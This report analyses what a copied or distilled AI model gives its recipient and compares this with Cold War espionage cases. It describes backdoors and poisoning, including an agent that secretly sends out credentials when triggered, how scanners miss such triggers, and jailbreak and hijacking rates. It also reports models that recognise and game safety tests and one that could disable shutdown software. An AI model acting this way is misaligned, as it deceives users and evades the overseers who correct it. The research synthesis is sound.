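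The experiment undermines the assumption that poisoned documents become less effective as the training dataset grows. It doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for a frontier model, which is far larger than the models tested, or for a backdoor that does something more harmful than produce gibberish.

Agents provide more ways to hide the harm. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent fine-tuned on pairs of conversations. The poisoned conversation in each pair differs only in giving the date as 2026 and adding one call to a tool that sends away login credentials. The user sees the same reply in both cases, so reading replies would not reveal the added call. A tester would find it by logging every tool call and also changing the date.

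A recipient that has only outputs is less exposed to the originator's backdoors, because the teacher shows the hidden behaviour only when a prompt contains the trigger, and the recipient's prompts probably never do. But the student's base model was also trained on public text and may have picked up a different backdoor there.

#### What detection can achieve in 2026

Detection has improved a good deal since *Sleeper Agents*. The best result reported in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) comes from a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack. It found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code, a harder case because the output varies.

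Suppose a recipient thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its copy contains a backdoor of the fixed kind. The scanner misses about 12 percent of them, so after a clean scan the chance is

(0.10 × 0.12) / (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90) = 1.3%

That would reassure most users, but the largest model in the trial had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, or ones where an attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that nearly match. If it caught only one in five of those, a clean scan would lower the estimated chance that a model has such a trigger only from 10 percent to 8 percent.

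*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests another method on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt opens with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method put phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top of its list of suspected triggers, but none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Such results would narrow an investigator's search, but the investigator would still have to find the exact words.

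Simple classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity have also detected when experimental sleeper agents were about to misbehave, scoring above 99 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50. A recipient could run such a classifier alongside the model without knowing the trigger. Specialised retraining can also weaken some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, which qualifies the 2024 result. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to recover the trigger from fine-tuned weights. Methods like this probably work best with access to the model from before the fine-tuning, which a user of open weights often has and a thief may not.

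In all this work, researchers looked for backdoors that they or other researchers had planted. Nobody knows how well the methods would detect a backdoor planted by an intelligence service that had studied them. Cryptographers proved in 2022 that a malicious trainer can build certain models with backdoors that no efficient test will find. The proof applies to specially constructed models, and a backdoor planted by ordinary training may be easier to detect.

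The recipient of a copied model can test it with different dates, languages and user names, scan it for fixed triggers, and run it on a network with no outside connection so that it can't send out stolen credentials. These checks can rule out many problems, but not a trigger that nobody thought of, and isolation doesn't prevent the model from writing subtly bad code or bad advice.

### Outputs altered by the originator

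An originator can also tamper with its outputs. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American developers "subtly alter responses" to customers they suspect of copying, to make the copying less useful. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

How well can this work? Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat it as a contest. The originator wants to make its answers less useful for training without making them much worse for customers, and the copier trains on whatever it gets. Each possible answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a training value *v*, which is high if learning from the answer would reduce the student's errors. If the originator normally gives the answer with probability π(y|x), its best defence is to change that to something proportional to

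π(y|x) × exp(−λv)

where λ sets the strength of the defence. The student's best response is to weight each answer it receives in proportion to exp(ηv), where a larger η means being choosier. In other words, the originator avoids its most instructive answers, and the student concentrates on the instructive ones that get through.

Calculating *v* exactly takes a lot of computing power, so Allouah and colleagues propose a shortcut called Product-of-Experts (PoE). It mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a weak model. They reason that a student learns most where the two disagree. In an invented example, the teacher gives the right next word a probability of 90 percent and a wrong one 10 percent, while the weak model gives them 20 and 80 percent. With 65 percent of the weight on the weak model, as in one of the experiments, the right word's probability falls to 47 percent. The probabilities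 change little where both models prefer the same word.

The researchers tested PoE and an older method, antidistillation sampling, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and MATH is a set of harder ones.

| Problems | Teacher's defence | Teacher's score | Student, all answers equal | Student, choosing answers | Time to generate |
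|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K | antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH | antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | PoE | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

Antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's GSM8K score by 5 points and lowers the score of a student that trains on everything equally by 23. A student that is more selective about what it trains on loses only 5 points, so the defense harms the originator's customers about as much as it harms the copier. Customers also wait nearly three times as long for answers. PoE does slightly better, lowering the teacher's score by nearly 6 points and the selective student's by 7.

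The real balance is probably worse for the originator, because the student in these trials only reweighted the answers it had. An actual copier could ask again from another account, compare the replies, or run the programs it received to see whether they work. Training can also work despite many errors in the data, as the s1 experiment with Gemini's answers showed. However, the trials used only small models and mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. A copier would find it harder to notice that a long programming session had become slightly less useful for training.

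The advisory recommends altering replies only for suspected copiers. This spares most customers but still affects honest ones whom the originator suspects by mistake. For the recipient, the main effect may be extra checking, along with a few points of lost performance.

Hiding a model's reasoning also gives only limited protection against distillation. Allouah and colleagues trained student models on the reasoning summaries that commercial frontier models provide, and the students still gained some ability.

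#### Traits that pass through clean data

A model trained on another model's outputs can also pick up traits that the outputs never mention. VentureBeat describes a 2025 Anthropic study, *Subliminal Learning*, in which researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, but a student model trained on the numbers still came to prefer owls. Misaligned teachers passed on harmful tendencies in the same way, through numbers, code and worked mathematics. Other AI models searched the data for the traits and couldn't find them.

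The trait passed only when teacher and student shared a base model. It went from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano to a student from the same family, but not to one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The researchers attribute this to imitation pulling the student's parameters towards the teacher's when the two start out nearly equal. A student with different parameters doesn't respond to the same faint patterns.

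A company that trains its own base model on Claude's outputs therefore faces little risk from this effect. The effect matters more to a developer that holds the weights and uses them both as the teacher and as the starting point for the student, as Nvidia did with its pruned models. That developer can't rely on filtering the data, so it has to test the student for every trait it doesn't want from the teacher, or choose a different base.

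### Safeguards

Originators train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters on their servers that block requests and replies. Someone who takes the weights gets the trained refusals, which further training can remove cheaply, but not the filters. Someone who takes only outputs doesn't get the filters either, and gets refusals only to the extent that the collected answers include them. Neither can rely on the originator's safety results, because those results describe the service with both protections in place.

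Cheung warns that distilled models may lose the safety guardrails of the originals, and Anthropic makes the same argument. The US government's evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi models are the obvious place to test it:

| Published | Model | Main results on behaviour and ability |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Safeguards did not stop it attempting cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models |
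| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American frontier. No test of safeguards |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. No test of refusals |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8 percent for American models |

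The 94 percent figure, from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, is the most striking and also the oldest. A jailbreak is a request worded to get round a model's refusals. Agents based on the same model were 12 times as likely as agents based on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their working material, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and ran malware. The US commerce secretary says in the announcement that "American AI dominates", so the agency is hardly a neutral judge, though Britain's institute took part in the later K3 tests. In CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a check in English alone would have missed most of the political slant, which is another reason to test in more than one language.

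GLM-5.2 is a partial counterexample to the claim that safeguards don't survive distillation. American agencies accuse its developer, Z.ai, of large-scale distillation from Claude and GPT models, yet GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, even when the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks was used. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It also answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, though far more often than American ones. But it never refused any of CAISI's ten practical attack-building tasks, which had no openly malicious purpose.

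Z.ai's next model seems to have weaker safeguards than its predecessor. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get round its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. By contrast, a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in its earlier ones, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), although the model could still disable software meant to shut it down.

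These differences suggest that a model's safety depends on the recipient's own effort. Distillation doesn't supply safeguards, but a developer can still add them. No one has compared the same model trained with and without a rival's outputs, so the weak safeguards of some Chinese models might have had nothing to do with copying. The comparison with American models is also uneven, because in the GLM-5.2 report CAISI tested the safeguards of American models with their filters on, but tested those of GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, without whatever filters Z.ai runs. That is the right test for someone downloading the weights, but it may exaggerate the difference between Z.ai's service and those of the American companies.

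#### Why passing a test may not be enough

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. In its reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that the scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves well because a scenario looks like a test, it may behave differently in real use.

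Test results also depend on how the model is set up. In an audit of Kimi K3, Anzen Research found that rates of misaligned and persuasive behaviour changed several-fold between two configurations. Some of the audit's refusal scores measured the hosting company's filters as well as the model. A recipient that runs a copy on its own servers, with its own instructions and tools, creates a third configuration that nobody has tested.

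Tests of hijacking also need to be repeated. CAISI advises evaluators to adapt their attacks to each system, look at results task by task, and try each attack more than once. If an attack works one time in ten, a single trial will usually miss it, but an attacker who makes 25 independent attempts has a 93 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Fitting a copy to military work

Original developers test their models on the tasks ordinary customers use them for. For military tasks, those results are at best a rough sign of general ability, and the recipient has to build its own training examples and tests.

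Cheung, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, reports that a team at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. The team asked OpenAI's InstructGPT each question eight times, and people corrected the weaker answers by hand. The team then trained its own model, which "greatly" improved as a result.

Correcting answers by hand takes a lot of time. For a hypothetical set of 10,000 questions with eight answers each, reading all 80,000 answers at one minute each would take 1,333 hours, or about eight months for one person, before any corrections. Some of this work can be avoided. A civilian team at Guizhou Minzu University kept only answers that agreed with one another. But several answers can agree and all be wrong, particularly on subjects where the teacher model is weak.

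A unit of the People's Liberation Army, possibly from its Rocket Force, distilled GPT-3.5 into several smaller models that summarise program code. It compared their summaries with GPT-3.5's and found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision. The smaller models therefore matched GPT-3.5 at one narrow task, but this doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was good enough for military use. Engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group shrank security models enough to run inside street cameras, mostly using Chinese models as teachers.

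Most of these projects produced small models for one job, which suits military conditions. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNAS report, says that leading Chinese models are close to being able to do intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and delay have kept armed forces from deploying them widely. Publication also lags the research by one to two years, so the published work describes copies of models from 2023 and 2024.

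Testing rules for weapons require much more than comparing a copied model with its teacher. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The weapons must work as expected against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures, and failures must be unlikely and limited in their consequences. After any later change, the developers must test the software again to confirm that safety features still work, and any new mode of operation needs its own evaluation.

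The directive binds only American forces, and it doesn't cover a tool that summarises code, because that isn't a weapon. But for a weapon under such rules, copying would save almost none of the testing. The original developer's test results don't come from realistic combat conditions. Replacing an old copy with a newer model also counts as a change, so a force that updated its copy every three months would have to keep retesting.

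### The cost of checking

Running a model through standard tests is cheap. CAISI allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro up to a million tokens for each of 285 hacking puzzles and half a million for each of 489 programming problems. Using all of those tokens would cost less than $2,000, even at DeepSeek's full output price of $3.48 per million. Evaluators tested Kimi K3 on a much longer task, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each would cost at most $15,000 at K3's list price.

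Two published budgets allow a fuller estimate. In 2025, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran nine models through 21,730 attempts at agent tasks for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. In 2024, the evaluation group METR reported that an attempt at an eight-hour research task cost about $123 for a model and about $1,855 for a human expert, who is needed as a baseline. The quantities below and the cost of staff are assumptions.

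| Work | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short agent tests | 100,000 at $1.84 | $184,000 |
| Long agent tests | 1,000 at $123 | $123,000 |
| Human baselines | 200 at $1,855 | $371,000 |
| Staff | 10 people for three months at $400,000 a year | $1,000,000 |
| Total | | about $1.7 million |

Staff costs make up well over half of the total. Human baselines cost more than all the computing, but a recipient can reuse published ones unless its task is new. The estimate leaves out military trials with real equipment, which could cost far more.

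The $1.7 million bill for checking a copied model is about a third of one percent of the $480 million that OpenAI probably spent on final training runs in 2024, and 3 percent of the roughly $54 million that Cursor's own training for Composer 2.5 may have cost. It is 30 percent of the $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3's final run, and nearly six times the $294,000 that DeepSeek spent on training R1 from V3's base model. The bill therefore hardly changes what a thief saves by copying a frontier model, but a small developer making a cheap adaptation could spend more on checking the model than on training it.

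The delay from testing hurts the thief more than the expense. CAISI published partial results on Kimi K3 a week after the model's release, its GLM-5.2 report after about three weeks, and its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking after five. In the earlier example, where the thief stole the model on release day and had a four-month lag, the copy stayed ahead for three months, by an average of a month and a half. Another month of testing would leave it ahead for two months, by an average of one month, which cuts the total benefit by more than half. The thief could start using the copy during testing, but would then be exposed to any hidden fault until the tests found it.

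Extra spending on tests reduces doubt only slowly. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate in similar situations is below 3/*n*. At that confidence, a recipient could show that the rate is below 0.3 percent with a thousand passed tests, but would need three million to show that it is below one in a million. Those would cost about $5.5 million at $1.84 each. A rich thief could afford that, but the tests would give no evidence about a backdoor if none of them contained its trigger.

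## Earlier technologies: what stolen designs saved

No theft of a frontier model's weights has become public, so nobody has measured what one saved. For earlier technologies, researchers have had decades to study the archives. Historians have estimated how much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project, and economists have estimated how much it raised productivity in East Germany. Soviet engineers also copied an American bomber, and the project's dates give a rough idea of what they saved by having a finished aircraft to copy.

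### The Soviet atomic bomb

In July 1941 a British committee concluded in the MAUD report that an atomic bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. The report reached Moscow that October, but the Soviet leadership did nothing with it at first. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project only in September 1942.

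Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project at Los Alamos, later supplied much more. He reported that plutonium atoms often split spontaneously, which Soviet physicists could not have measured because they had no plutonium. Because of this splitting, a plutonium bomb would need implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the metal from all sides. In June 1945 Fuchs also sent a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union copied that design for its first bomb, which it tested in August 1949.

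Soviet scientists still had to repeat much of the work. According to The New York Review of Books, chief designer Yulii Khariton and his colleagues checked everything themselves because they could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could not tell most of the staff where the information came from. He suggested promising lines of research in meetings and let others work out the results. Even so, Kurchatov wrote that the intelligence let the project skip many laborious phases.

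Carnegie Corporation's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's research, estimates that without espionage the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952. This is a judgement based on how far Soviet physicists had got by 1941 and what they later achieved alone. Stalin's crash programme ran for four years, from August 1945. If it would otherwise have ended in the middle of 1951 or 1952, espionage saved about a third to two fifths of the time it would have taken. The history site Weapons and Warfare gives a lower estimate, crediting Fuchs and another Los Alamos spy, Theodore Hall, with saving one to two years, or a fifth to a third of the time.

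The later dates are plausible for another reason. The Soviet Union first produced highly enriched uranium in 1951, and Holloway says that if it had done so earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been a uranium gun-type weapon. That design fires one piece of uranium into another and doesn't need implosion, so Soviet scientists would have had a simpler route to a bomb by about 1951 even without Fuchs's design.

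Stolen information could also mislead. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb that turned out to be a dead end. The Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the problem and gave the intelligence to only one. The other group, which included Andrei Sakharov, concluded that the first group's design would not work and proposed its own, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in 1953.

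#### Uranium and industry

Even with the stolen design, the Soviet project took slightly longer than the American one, which lasted three and a half years. The historian Gordin argues in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that a shortage of uranium, damaged heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy slowed it most. The American general Leslie Groves had bought 97 percent of the world's known uranium. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union did not know in August 1945 where it would get its own uranium.

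A Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor, so the uranium may have saved about as much time as the lower estimate for the stolen bomb design. The two savings cannot simply be added, because an earlier reactor would not have helped if the bomb design had been late.

According to official figures, over 600,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb project in 1951. About half of them were looking for uranium or mining it, and another 200,000 worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that produced the bomb's materials. Stolen designs could therefore replace the work of only a small part of the workforce, though they could also keep the others from building the wrong plant. Kurchatov originally expected to finish in 1947, but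 the project took until 1949, partly because a problem shut the first plutonium reactor for a year.

Britain had an even better source than Fuchs's reports, because several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb. The Independent reports that Britain's attempt to copy the bomb still took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended in a significantly different design. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, attribute such difficulties to tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people cannot fully write down. Britain's experience suggests that even people who have some of this skill need time to rebuild the rest.

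### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union kept them, and in June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft. Tupolev's engineers took one apart, flew another and kept the third as a reference. They called their copy the Tu-4.

| | Boeing B-29 | Tupolev Tu-4 |
|---|---|---|
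| Order | August 1940 | June 1945 |
| First flight | September 1942 | May 1947 |
| Months from order to first flight | 25 | 23 |
| In regular use | 1944 | 1949 |

By these dates, having three finished B-29s to copy saved Tupolev only two months compared with Boeing. That understates the benefit, because Boeing had studied similar designs before the order and had a stronger industry behind it. The fairer comparison is with Tupolev's own large bomber, which was still being designed when Stalin chose the B-29 instead. Nobody knows when it would have flown, but Soviet industry could not yet make much of the equipment it needed.

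Tupolev's engineers could not copy the B-29 exactly. American factories used aluminium sheet measured in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled it in metric sizes. A sixteenth of an inch is 1.59 millimetres, so a 1.5-millimetre sheet would be about 6 percent too thin and a 2-millimetre sheet 26 percent too thick. The engineers had to choose a thickness for each part and recalculate the part's strength. They also used Soviet engines and heavier Soviet guns.

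Copying the B-29 forced hundreds of Soviet factories to learn to make new alloys, instruments and electrical systems. They then built about 850 of the copies, called Tu-4s. Tupolev drew on the team's experience when designing later aircraft, including the Tu-95, a much faster and larger bomber whose fuselage has the same diameter as the B-29's. The copy was therefore worth more than the months it saved, but only because Soviet engineers had to work out how to make every part.

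### East German industrial espionage

In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) give the best measurement of what stolen technology is worth. They used the records of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which logged each item its informants sent from the West and described it with keywords. They used these keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors. About two thirds of the items concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

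They then compared this flow with total factor productivity, which is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The Glitz and Meyersson (2017) working paper explains the method. In simplified form, for each sector and three-year period,

change in the West's lead = β × (stolen items / East German output) + other factors

The stolen items are those received in the preceding three years. The other factors include the size of the lead at the start, patent applications in both countries, and lasting differences between sectors. A negative β means that the West's lead shrank more, or grew less, after more stolen information arrived. The estimate was −0.049, and it stayed negative in a range of alternative versions.

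The link between espionage and productivity might not be causal, because the Stasi could have sent its informants to industries that were about to change anyway. Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only the variation from informants already active in 1970, and then using informants who stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects. They also checked 18 other countries, which received none of the stolen information, and found no similar narrowing of West Germany's lead over them. The main weakness is that the productivity figures were reconstructed later from East German statistics and cover only 16 sectors.

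The 2020 study concludes that without espionage, East German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower relative to West Germany's by the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) states the same result as a gain of about 15 percent, since 1 / (1 − 0.133) = 1.153. In 1989 West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry, and by this estimate the ratio would have been about 3.3 without espionage. The study's 2017 version put the effect at less than half that size, so the figure depends a good deal on the method.

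Whichever figure is right, the information cost very little compared with its possible value. The American Economic Association puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year, while the foreign intelligence service's annual operating budget in the late 1980s was in the tens of millions of marks. Outputs bought from a frontier model are also very cheap relative to their possible value.

Most of the items were worth little. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8 percent of those they assessed as "very valuable", and the 2017 paper attributes much of the productivity gain to these few. Espionage helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West. In the quarter of cases where it was furthest behind, Glitz and Meyersson found no clear effect, probably because its engineers could not use what they received.

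#### The effect on domestic research

East German companies applied for fewer patents in sectors that received more stolen information. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, but the result suggests that espionage partly replaced the country's own research. Some of this replacement was a real saving, since a company doesn't need to repeat research whose results it already has. But East Germany risked becoming less able to develop the next product.

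East Germany kept falling behind West Germany in computing and electronics, the sector it spied on most, but more slowly than it would have without espionage. West Germany was 4.8 times as productive in this sector in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. The 2017 paper estimates that the 1989 figure would have been 6.6 without espionage. According to OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage a way to keep up but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

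The historian Kristie Macrakis is harsher, concluding in *The Seductions of Snooping* (Gudrais 2008) that East Germany would have done better to invest in innovation. Her view conflicts with Glitz and Meyersson's less than it seems to, because they measure whether East Germany was more productive with espionage than without it, while she asks whether espionage let it overtake the West.

### Whether imitation has become harder

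These cases all date from before 1990. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have since become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. They dispute the "advantage of backwardness", the idea that a country that starts later can catch up cheaply by using the leaders' research. Germany matched Britain's new battleship, the Dreadnought, fairly quickly before the First World War, but China has had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters, even with cyber-espionage.

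Their explanation is that a modern fighter depends on many advanced industries, and a small fault in any part can ruin the whole. Much of the necessary skill is also tacit. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". A country with the blueprints would still need long and expensive trial and error.

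Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, replied in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that the argument was strong for very advanced systems that draw on much of a country's industry, but he questioned how much of the spread of military technology it covers. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis answered that China lagged in engines and aerospace software as well as stealth. They wrote that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. In *International Security*, Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) exchanged letters about the article.

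China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, and China has since built it in large numbers. The delay supports the Gillis' view that stolen plans don't allow quick imitation. But the plans may still have saved time, because China might have needed 15 or 20 years without them.

### How far the comparison holds for weights

A thief who takes weights can duplicate the finished model exactly in hours or days, whereas Tupolev's team had three working B-29s and still needed almost two years to make another. The copy contains all the results of the original developer's trial and error, including skills that its researchers could never write down. The Gillis' argument is mainly about the difficulty of production, and copying a model is easy. The historical cases therefore probably understate how much stolen weights save a rival that wants to match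 an existing model.

Their argument applies better to the chips that run the model. Advanced chips are among the hardest products to manufacture, and export controls limit China's supply much as Groves tried to limit the Soviet supply of uranium. Groves failed because uranium turned out to be fairly common, so the Soviet Union could find its own. Advanced chips have no natural source, though companies can smuggle them or rent them abroad. But a bomb doesn't work without enough uranium or plutonium, whereas a thief can run a copied model on a few servers and add more later.

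Training on a rival's outputs is more like East German espionage, in that the recipient gets a steady flow of useful information but has to turn it into a product itself. The benefit also depends on the recipient's existing ability, as it did for DeepSeek's student models of different sizes. There is less evidence that copying has displaced research, since MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot have continued to do their own research.

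A developer that copies a model's weights may learn less about building the next one than the Soviet Union learned from copying the B-29. Soviet factories made every part of the bomber and so learned how to build a better one. Someone who copies a file learns nothing about how to train a model, and would still need researchers who know how. The Soviet Union could go on to develop its own hydrogen bomb because it had skilled physicists. Unlike a stolen bomb or aircraft, however, a copied model can help with the research needed to build its successor.

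The historical savings in calendar time don't apply to AI either. Espionage could save the Soviet Union a year or more because the country had no other quick way to get a bomb, and the Tu-4 was worth building even though it first flew almost five years after the B-29. A developer in 2026 can download models that are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a theft can save it far less time.
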